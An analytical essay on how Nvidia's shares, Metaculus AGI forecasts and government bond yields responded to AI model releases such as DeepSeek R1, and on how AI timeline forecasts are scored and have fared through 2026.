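A year after the sell-off, Reinicke's *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* pointed to the cloud companies' rising budgets and a 58 per cent gain in Nvidia's shares since the fall. The budgets are evidence about demand for chips. The share price also depends on how much investors will pay for each dollar of profit from that demand, which can move in the opposite direction to demand itself.

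BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia shares no longer bulletproof as DeepSeek fears linger* (2025) reported on 12 February that Nvidia's shares were still more than 11 per cent below their January record, although the company's four largest customers had announced higher budgets. Investors were paying about 30 times expected earnings, compared with a five-year average of more than 40.

The gap was far wider in November 2026. On 17 November Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year. Three days later its shares fell 14 per cent to close at $125.53, 48 per cent below their high for the year. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had resigned the week before, and shares across the industry were falling.

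CNA (2026) attributed the wider sell-off to the debt behind new data centres, rising costs, proposed tariffs, inflation, and Democratic victories in the American midterm elections, which investors expected to bring stricter regulation. Bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, were yielding almost 18 per cent, so lenders saw a serious risk of default. Good results no longer helped share prices. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported that shares in the server maker Dell fell 7.2 per cent the day after it raised its forecasts for the third time that year.

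Neither account gives a cheaper model as the cause, but investors were asking whether the spending would pay off. Luria had asked a similar question in January 2025. If the spending does not pay off, he will have been right about the customers' returns, even though Nvidia's sales grew.

On 24 January 2025, before the R1 sell-off, Nvidia's shares cost about 30 times the yearly earnings of $4.75 a share implied by Morgan Stanley's target. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion, or about $2.71 a share, which is $10.84 a year at that rate. At $125.53, the shares cost less than 12 times that amount. Earnings were 2.3 times the earlier forecast, but the share price was lower because the price-to-earnings multiple had fallen by about 60 per cent. This compares a forecast with a current rate of profit, and using forecasts for both dates would probably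 make the fall in the multiple look larger, since Nvidia expected its revenue to keep growing.

### How the verdict depends on the date

Nvidia's share prices in January 2025 and November 2026 are directly comparable because the number of shares barely changed. The fall of $24.11 a share on 27 January 2025 erased $593.7 billion, which implies about 24.6 billion shares. On 23 November 2026 a rise of $39.52 a share added $952 billion, according to Habertürk's *952 milyar dolarlık geri dönüş* (2026), which implies 24.1 billion. A two-for-one split, which replaces each share with two worth half as much, would have doubled the number.

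The table compares later prices with the closes just before and just after the R1 sell-off. The January 2026 price is calculated from Reinicke's 58 per cent figure.

| End date | Share price | Change since 24 January 2025 ($142.62) | Change since 27 January 2025 ($118.51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | about $140 | −2% | +18% |
| January 2026 | about $187 | +31% | +58% |
| 6 October 2026 | $239.24 | +68% | +102% |
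| 20 November 2026 | $125.53 | −12% | +6% |
| 23 November 2026 | $165.05 | +16% | +39% |
| 4 December 2026 | $138.81 | −3% | +17% |

The February price comes from Quartz's *Nvidia stock has clawed almost all the way back* (2025), the October record from IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Lost $2.75T in 45 Days, Then Shares Surged 31%* (2026), and the December close from finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Dec. 4* (2026).

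The gain also depends on the starting date. Reinicke's 58 per cent is for someone who bought at the bottom of the sell-off. Someone who already owned the shares on the Friday before had gained about 31 per cent, but by 20 November 2026 had lost 12 per cent.

On that day Nvidia's shares were below their price before R1. One trading day later they had risen 31 per cent, to above that price, after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. That rise was larger than the fall R1 supposedly caused, and it had nothing to do with the cost of AI. On 4 December the shares fell below their pre-R1 price again, so whether that price looked too high depended on the day of the comparison. The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) linked the 4 December fall to the delayed filing, and falls in other AI shares to a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets.

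Chance could also explain much of a change over so long a period. With the same illustrative σ of 3 per cent a day, the 58 per cent gain in a year has a t-statistic of only about 1.2, even before subtracting the market's rise.

Price targets avoid part of the problem of choosing an end date to suit the argument, because analysts usually set them for a year ahead. Citi and Cantor Fitzgerald left their Nvidia targets unchanged after R1, at $175 and $200, and both were within about 7 per cent of the share price in January 2026. Morgan Stanley's reduced target of $152 was 19 per cent too low. But this comparison covers only one share on one date, and ten months later Morgan Stanley's target was the closest of the three.

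## Crowd forecasts and bond yields around model releases

Crowd forecasts and government bond yields depend less on any single company than Nvidia's share price does, which reflects its competitors, managers and accounts as well as the outlook for AI. The forecasting website Metaculus publishes a median forecast of when general AI will arrive. Long-term bond yields depend partly on how rich people expect to be decades from now, so they should change if investors come to believe that AI will transform the economy.

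### What Metaculus asks

Economists have tracked these forecasts using a question, open since August 2020, about when someone will first build, test and publicly announce a general AI system. To qualify, a single system must do well on several knowledge tests and pass a Turing test whose judges actively try to expose it as a machine. It also needs robotic skills, such as assembling something complicated from written instructions, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

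Unlike the Automated Coder, this milestone requires robotics. A cheap language model does little to improve robots, so a forecaster could move the Automated Coder's date years earlier without changing the date for this milestone.

Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts when it calculates the median. Under one rule it has used, a forecast's weight is proportional to e^√n, where n is 1 for the participant with the oldest forecast, 2 for the next oldest, and so on. Among 1,800 participants, the roughly 60 with the newest forecasts would hold half the weight. The median can therefore move when a few dozen active participants change their forecasts.

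Metaculus scores participants for accuracy, but only after it has settled a question, which could take decades for AI timelines. Participants do not trade on the answer, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that the site is not a prediction market. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, expect Metaculus forecasts to respond to news more slowly than financial markets do.

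### How the date has moved

The Decoder reported that the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year early this decade. It has moved much less since. The table combines readings from the question's page with two from Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), for the start of 2025 and late January 2026. The last reading in the table comes from a copy of the question's page that Longterm Wiki stored.

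| Date of reading | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 or earlier | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | not given |
| August 2025 or earlier | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | not given |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | not given |

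In the year after R1's release, the median forecast date moved later by 28 months. Wiblin points to the rising cost of improving reasoning models and to their narrowness. Training them on mathematics and code had not made them much better at messier tasks, such as booking a flight.

Some of this movement requires no news. Suppose forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that general AI would arrive during 2025. Once the year has passed without it, they spread that probability over later dates, and the new median is the old 55th percentile. With a distribution like the first one in the table, that is about a year later than the old median.

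These readings don't show how forecasters reacted to R1, because the April 2030 median could date from before or after its release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) plots how far the median moved around each of 47 releases, including R1, but gives no numbers for individual models. Björkegren finds that the median shifted similarly around open and closed models, so forecasters did not treat open models as a different kind of news about when general AI would arrive.

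Even an exact figure for R1 would be hard to interpret, because other models came out during the measurement period. Björkegren measures from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, which for R1 means from late December 2024 to about 10 February 2025. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January, and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day.

### Why AI could move interest rates

A government bond pays fixed amounts on fixed dates. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so the yield falls when the price rises. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $65.95 at a yield of 4.25 per cent and $66.59 at 4.15 per cent. Those yields differ by 10 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

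Andrews and Farboodi study bonds because they are simpler than shares. A share price can change because investors expect different profits or because they value future money differently. The payments on a government bond are fixed, so if investors trust the government to pay, the bond's price changes only when they value future money differently.

Investors value future money less if they expect to be rich when it arrives. People therefore have less reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone much wealthier, and the same is true if they expect it to cause human extinction. In either case, the government has to offer a higher yield to find buyers for its bonds. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or put them out of work may save more as a precaution, which would lower yields.

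Andrews and Farboodi's appendix turns this into a formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, on a loan that starts some years from now and runs for n years. Without the parts unrelated to AI, it is approximately

r = ρ + δ + γ × g − ½ × γ² × n × σ²

Here ρ is people's impatience and g is the yearly consumption growth they expect. δ is the yearly chance of an event after which savings no longer matter, either extinction or an abundance so great that nobody needs money. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and σ is the uncertainty about growth.

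With γ at 2, the interest rate rises by two points for each additional percentage point of expected growth, and by one point for each additional percentage point in the yearly chance of extinction. Uncertainty lowers the rate on a ten-year loan by 0.2 points if σ is one percentage point and by 1.8 points if σ is three. A large enough increase in uncertainty could therefore cancel the effect of faster growth.

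Chow, Halperin and Mazlish linked AI to interest rates in earlier work. They also compared countries and found, as Andrews and Farboodi report, that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. The simplest prediction is therefore that yields rise when a new model makes powerful AI seem closer.

### Thirty releases by four companies

Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. In the July 2026 version of their study, yields fell on average around major model releases, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a bond with a single payment 30 years away by about 3 per cent. The study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these companies because their models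 ranked most consistently near the top of a public leaderboard.

The fall began 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before the release, which early access for a few outside testers does not easily explain. METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

A fall of 10 basis points is too small to detect around a single release. If a long-term yield normally moves 6 basis points a day, it will typically drift about 33 basis points over the 31 trading days from 15 before a release to 15 after it. Averaging 30 separate periods would reduce the typical error to about 6 basis points. Extending the window to 30 days on either side would raise that error to about 9 basis points, which is why the longer window gives weaker results.

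The periods overlap, however. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so a typical day that year falls within the longer windows of three or four releases. Andrews and Farboodi account for this with a regression that assumes the effects of overlapping releases add up. They acknowledge that this approach works fully only if every release has the same effect.

The study then divided the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved over the 15 trading days before and after each one. The median date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where it moved earlier. This grouping is crude because the median tends to drift later when nothing happens, so some of the 13 releases may have brought no news.

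The same two groups of releases had little apparent effect on share prices. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved unusually, except briefly early in the window. This is weak evidence that the releases had little effect on Nvidia, because if its shares normally move by 3 per cent a day, an average gain or loss of 10 per cent around 17 releases could still be chance.

### Could it be chance?

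Andrews and Farboodi first compared the real release dates with random ones. For each year, they drew as many random trading days as there had been releases, and they repeated the calculation 5,000 times. If few of the random sets show a fall as large as the one around the real dates, chance is an unlikely explanation. This test assumes that companies' release dates are effectively random within a year.

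The second test keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another, but assumes that yields behave similarly throughout the period. It also needs many months of data after the last release, so it covers only the 22 release dates before 7 July 2025.

The table gives p-values, the probabilities of results at least this extreme if releases had no effect. They are corrected for testing bonds of many maturities at once.

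| Test | Releases | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | All | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Random dates | Metaculus date moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Random dates | Metaculus date moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Shifted yields | All | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Shifted yields | Metaculus date moved earlier | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Shifted yields | Metaculus date moved later | 1.000 | 1.000 |

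There is fairly good evidence that yields fell in the weeks around releases that brought the Metaculus date forward. The evidence that they stayed low for six weeks is weaker, because it comes from the longer window, where only one of the six results is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

A third test uses the size of each change as well as its direction. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved, then compared the rankings. With the shorter window, the correlation for ten-year bonds was about 0.5. The p-value across all maturities was 0.003 with the shorter window and 0.441 with the longer one.

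The figure of 0.003 probably overstates the evidence. The test treats the 30 releases as separate observations, but xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day. Their windows share 30 of 31 trading days, so the changes in yields and in the Metaculus date are almost the same for both. The random-date test has a milder version of this problem, since random dates cluster less than real ones. The shifted-yield results are more reliable on this point, although they use fewer releases.

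Other news could also have moved yields. GPT-4 and Claude, for instance, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. But the decline remained when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one release, and when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. When they left out certain pairs or trios of releases, yields still fell, but the decline was no longer statistically significant.

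R1 itself is one source of other news. DeepSeek is not in the main sample, but the windows for Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini include 27 January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. If investors who sold shares that day bought government bonds, the regression would attribute some of the resulting fall in yields to the Google and OpenAI releases.

### Open models and the opposite result

All the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed. Björkegren extended an earlier version of their study to 47 models, 23 of them open, by adding releases from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others. Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points in the 15 trading days before and after the median closed release, but rose by about 10 around the median open release. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero.

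A regression that allows for overlapping windows gives somewhat larger effects. Fifteen days after a release, the 30-year yield was 17.6 basis points lower for closed models (p = 0.01) and 12.8 basis points higher for open ones (p = 0.06). Björkegren is less confident about the rise around open models than about the fall around closed ones or the gap between the two groups. In several of his checks, including those with shorter windows, he could not clearly distinguish the rise from the general trend in yields.

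For inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, the gap was 15 to 18 basis points, roughly half the gap for ordinary bonds. Part of the difference between open and closed releases therefore seems to come from inflation expectations, which rose after open releases and fell after closed ones. The formula for real interest rates does not cover that part.

The timing of the releases may also contribute to the gap between open and closed models. Thirteen of the 23 open models came out in 2024, compared with eight of the 24 closed ones. Björkegren subtracts a single trend for the whole period, while Andrews and Farboodi compare each release with other dates in the same year. If yields tended to rise in 2024 for unrelated reasons, his method would attribute some of that rise to open models. When he used only releases from 2023 and 2024, the gap remained, but the rise around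 open models was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Some releases came so close together that their effects are almost impossible to separate. OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Opposite effects for the two can be estimated from nearly the same days only by relying on what happened around the other releases.

### Where the two studies conflict

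Björkegren also divided the model releases by whether the Metaculus date moved earlier or later, and found no meaningful difference in bond yields. That division is the most important one in Andrews and Farboodi's study.

| | Andrews and Farboodi | Björkegren |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2022 to December 2025 | November 2022 to August 2025 |
| Main sample | 30 dates, closed models only | 47 models, 23 of them open |
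| Days either side | 15 and 30 | 15 |
| Comparison | Random dates in the same year, and shifted yields | Trend over the whole period, with random dates as a check |
| Split by Metaculus | Clear fall only where the date moved earlier | No meaningful difference |

Mixing open and closed models could explain much of the conflict. If good news about AI lowers yields when the model is closed and raises them when it is open, average yields will change little across a group containing both. For closed models alone, Björkegren found that yields fell more when the Metaculus date had moved earlier, as Andrews and Farboodi did. But he calls these estimates extremely imprecise, so they can't settle whether the pattern holds.

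His finding of no difference is also weaker than it sounds. Assuming the same illustrative movement of 6 basis points a day, the gap between two halves of his sample would have a typical error of about 10 basis points, so he could easily have missed a true difference of 15.

Andrews and Farboodi also extended their sample, adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, including R1. Yields still fell where the Metaculus date moved earlier, but the result was less statistically significant. Open models make up a third of this larger sample and half of Björkegren's. If every closed release lowered yields by 10 basis points and every open one raised them by 10, yields would fall by an average of nearly 4 basis points in Andrews and Farboodi's larger sample and by almost nothing in Björkegren's. Whether AI releases lower yields on average therefore depends partly on how many open models a researcher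 includes.

The studies use different release dates for some models. Björkegren dates Gemini 2.0 to 11 December 2024, when Google announced it, while Andrews and Farboodi use the release of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January 2025. Windows of 15 trading days on either side of these dates do not overlap. The dates for Grok 1.5 also differ, at 28 March and 15 May 2024. Because there are so few releases, these choices can noticeably change an average.

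### Why would yields fall?

In the formula, yields fall when investors expect slower growth, see less chance of an extreme outcome, or become more uncertain. Greater uncertainty should lower long-term yields more than short-term ones, because its effect grows with n. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this pattern in inflation-protected bonds and found that yields had fallen by about the same amount at every maturity, which leaves slower expected growth and a smaller perceived chance of an extreme outcome as the formula's possible explanations.

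If changes in expected growth explain all of the movement in bond yields, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. The American economy normally grows by roughly 2 per cent a year, so investors would have cut their expectations by more than half of that as AI models became more capable. It is hard to see why faster progress in AI would lower expected growth.

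If changes in the perceived chance of extinction or unlimited abundance explain the whole change in bond yields, the yearly probability investors gave these outcomes fell by 2.93 percentage points over the 30 releases. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors must have put it at 2.93 per cent or more before ChatGPT came out. At that rate, the chance of either outcome within 30 years is 59 per cent, which few investors can have believed in November 2022.

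Andrews and Farboodi give another reason to doubt that extreme outcomes are the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not change the ratio of their prices. But among bonds of nine years or longer, ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones. The difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

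Yields may also fall even when investors expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI enriches shareholders, while people who mainly hold safe bonds gain little or lose wages. The bondholders expect to be poorer, so they save more. In Ricardo Caballero's version, the rich save more of any gain than other people do. If AI makes them richer, they buy safe assets with the extra money, which lowers bond yields.

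Both accounts avoid the odd conclusion that better AI means slower growth. But if good news about AI enriches shareholders, share prices should rise around the same releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear rise. Their test for Nvidia was too imprecise to settle this. The S&P 500 is less volatile, so the lack of a clear rise there is a somewhat bigger problem.

A fourth explanation, from Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, is that AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue, so buyers would accept a lower yield. In that case, the cost of insuring against an American default should also have fallen, but it barely moved around most releases. Government bonds would also have gained the most from good news, widening the gap between corporate and government yields, but the gap did not widen. Andrews and Farboodi treat this evidence as suggestive,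 because AI news may also change how risky corporate bonds are.

None of the four clearly explains why yields fell when the Metaculus date moved earlier but did not rise when it moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the date reflects only part of the news. They point to another Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The probability on that question rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases that moved the general AI date later, and by 1.3 points around the other 17. Those 13 releases may therefore also have been good news about AI progress, but less so than the others. However, the probability had passed 95 per cent by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the earliest releases.

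### What open models can show about cheapness

Björkegren's result could be read as the bond market's response to cheap AI, since open models are usually cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. On that reading, investors learn from a closed release that AI has become more capable, and from an open release that more people can afford it. Wider use would then mean faster growth and higher yields.

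The result fits this account and several others equally well. Björkegren suggests that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and that these companies may borrow to do so, which would raise interest rates even if the models were no cheaper. Open models might also spread the gains from AI more widely, reversing the effects that Maresca and Caballero describe. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open model, and if investors think this makes a catastrophe more likely, yields should rise. Saving becomes less attractive whether investors expect abundance or fear extinction, so it is impossible to tell from bond yields alone which is behind a rise.

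Open models also tend to be further from the frontier, and many come from China. Björkegren checked whether a model's score, its distance from the best model of the time, or its Chinese origin could explain the difference, but none did so consistently. These checks can rule out only large effects. Nine of the 23 open models are Chinese, and with the illustrative daily movement used above, the estimated gap in yield changes between them and the other 14 would have a typical error of about 14 basis points, which is larger than the whole rise he found around open releases.

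Neither study includes prices. Several of the open releases were routine updates, such as Google's Gemma 1.1, which nobody regarded as a breakthrough in cost. R1 is one of the 23 releases, and the difference between open and closed models does not depend on any single release, so it is very weak evidence of how bond investors reacted to R1.

To test the effect of price directly, a researcher could rank releases by how far their prices fell below the usual downward trend, and include cheap closed models as well as open ones. If yields also rose after unexpectedly cheap closed models, price would be a better explanation than published weights. But the test would need many more releases. If Björkegren's 23 open models were split into a cheaper half and a more expensive half, each half's average would have a typical error of about 10 basis points, nearly as large as the effect.

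## How timeline revisions are scored, and the record so far

Nobody can score a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone until AI reaches it, and even then a single arrival date is weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave an 80 per cent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, so most arrival dates in the next four years would fit his forecast.

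In the meantime, researchers score forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, compare the pace of real events with a published scenario, and test whether the revisions look rational.

### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, define it as

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be right. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that some model will pass a benchmark by December. If one does, the score is 0.08. If none does, it is 1.28.

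Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent expects a score of 0.42 if they report 70 per cent and 0.50 if they report 90 per cent.

Atanasov and colleagues average the score over every day the question is open, so the timing of a revision matters as well as its size. Suppose a question stays open for 90 days and the answer is yes. A forecaster who moves from 50 to 90 per cent after 30 days scores 0.18, while one who does so after 60 days scores 0.34 (lower is better).

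### Testing the revisions themselves

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test of forecast revisions that can be used before the outcome is known. The test compares belief movement, the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability p, with the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). Uncertainty peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and is zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Forecasters who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain are probably reacting to noise.

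The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

On average, a rational forecaster's next probability must equal the current one, because anyone who expects to raise a probability tomorrow should raise it today. The average of p − q is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression.

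A forecaster might give a milestone a 0.5 chance of arriving by 2028, raise that to 0.8 after an impressive release, and lower it to 0.4 after a disappointing one. If the milestone then arrives by 2028, the movement is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.61, while uncertainty fell by only 0.25.

A rational forecaster can follow this path without overreacting, because the two quantities have to match only on average. For example, the first piece of news might have been equally likely to move the forecaster's probability to 0.8 or 0.2. From 0.8, the second piece of news might have had a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 0.4 and a two-in-three chance of raising it to 1. At 0.4, the milestone still had a 40% chance of arriving. This forecaster would follow the path above once in 15 times, and the average movement over all possible paths would be 0.25.

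A single path can count against a forecaster only if the movement is very large. In the 2019 draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 0.5 has less than a 5 per cent chance of moving by more than 2.69 in total. Their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31, still more than twice the movement in the example. For a set of forecasts, they recommend relying on the test only if the total movement is at least 3. A revision of 20 percentage points contributes 0.04, so reaching 3 would take 75 such revisions, and the AI Futures Project has published four updates since December 2025.

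### Why a date may drift

The test applies to probabilities, but most published timelines are dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that no series of expected values, however erratic, can prove a forecaster irrational unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was about the quantity. Median dates have the same problem, and they can also drift later simply because time passes, as with the Metaculus median.

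Suppose a milestone has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year until it does. While it has not arrived, the median forecast is always about 6.6 years away. Each year there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing happens and the median date moves a year later, and a 10 per cent chance that the milestone arrives, about six years before the old median. On average, the date moves between three and four months later each year, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

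The probability that the same milestone arrives within the first ten years starts at 65 per cent. If the first year passes without it, the probability falls to 61 per cent, and if it arrives during that year, the probability jumps to 100. These changes average out to zero, but an observer would see the small fall nine times out of ten. A run of revisions in one direction, whether to dates or probabilities, is therefore poor evidence of bias. That applies to the AI Futures Project's dates, which moved earlier three times in a row in 2026, and to the Metaculus median, which drifted later in 2025.

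### What good revisers do

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20 per cent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved by about the right amount.

The error may depend on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they would overreact to a single cheap model and underreact to stronger evidence such as METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of November's revisions were months overdue, which would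 be a version of the second mistake. The belief-movement test could hardly confirm this, because a single series of very small movements is never enough to reject the hypothesis that a forecaster is rational.

Atanasov and colleagues studied which habits go with accuracy among 515 people in a four-year forecasting tournament with 481 questions. They measured each person's habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other half. People who revised often and in small steps were the most accurate. An average forecaster made about two forecasts per question, moved by 20 percentage points at a time and had a Brier score of 0.36. Their model predicts a score of 0.33 for an otherwise similar person who moved by 10 points at a time, and 0.39 for one who moved by 31. Superforecasters, the tournament's name for its top 2 per cent each season, made about five forecasts per question and moved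 by 11 points.

Forecasters who revised in small steps were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Their accuracy doesn't show that others would improve by shrinking their revisions. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others but improved while the question was open. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 20 to 30 per cent larger, accuracy improved by only 0.3 per cent, so the steps were already about the right size.

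That seems to conflict with the 20 per cent excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in forecasts from the same tournament. Both could be true if forecasters moved their forecasts back and forth too much but still ended up a little too cautious.

The typical question in the tournament lasted 81 days, so its results may not apply to timelines of several years. They still give some reason to prefer the AI Futures Project's quarterly updates to a forecast left unchanged for years. The finding is about people's average habits over dozens of questions, so Kokotajlo's and Lifland's large revisions in April 2026 are not evidence of low skill.

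### Forecasts for 2025

The most detailed single-year record for AI is Epoch AI's review of a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. In the survey, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
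|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
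| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were too high for software repair and public concern, and too low for cybersecurity, computer use and, above all, revenue. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny. The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an outdated figure. The three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct figure.

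People who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted a year of benchmark results slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is partly because the two groups also disagree about what benchmarks show. A person can expect rapid gains on tests and still think AI is decades away from doing most jobs.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.32, 0.25 and 0.98, with an average of 0.52, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time. Most of the total comes from the third forecast. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

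### A longer test and a newer one

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the average probabilities each group assigned to what actually happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
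|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 1.91 and the specialists 1.67, both close to the worst possible. The forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and much more carbon capture than the world achieved, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The specialists did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate when the institute counted all 38 questions.

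Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the trend either. A forecaster who revises after every striking release should therefore have to show that the revised forecasts are more accurate than extending the trend.

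The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy on the early questions with their views of long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. This weakens the case for judging long-term forecasts by accuracy on nearer questions, because the best short-term forecasters don't share a long-term view that others could adopt. However, the long-term risks in the comparison were catastrophes by 2100. Short-term accuracy might be a better guide to when AI will automate programming, which many forecasts put at most a few years away.

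The Forecasting Research Institute has collected new forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its expert panel, LEAP, since the summer of 2025. The newest results are in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Todd, one of the panellists.

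| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most panellists) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 per cent reliability | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters), 3 hours (public) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
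| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time-horizon forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey closed. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May and used a record of 1.5 hours as its starting point, but METR published the new figure on 8 May.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline is biased toward finding them too low, because forecasts that were too high can't fail until the deadline passes. Questions about when an event will happen have the same bias, because they resolve early only if the event comes early. This bias can't explain gaps as large as those on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI passed the forecasts for the end of 2026 a year early.

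The forecasters did worst on research mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd himself had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the September result stands, his forecast gets a Brier score of 1.73.

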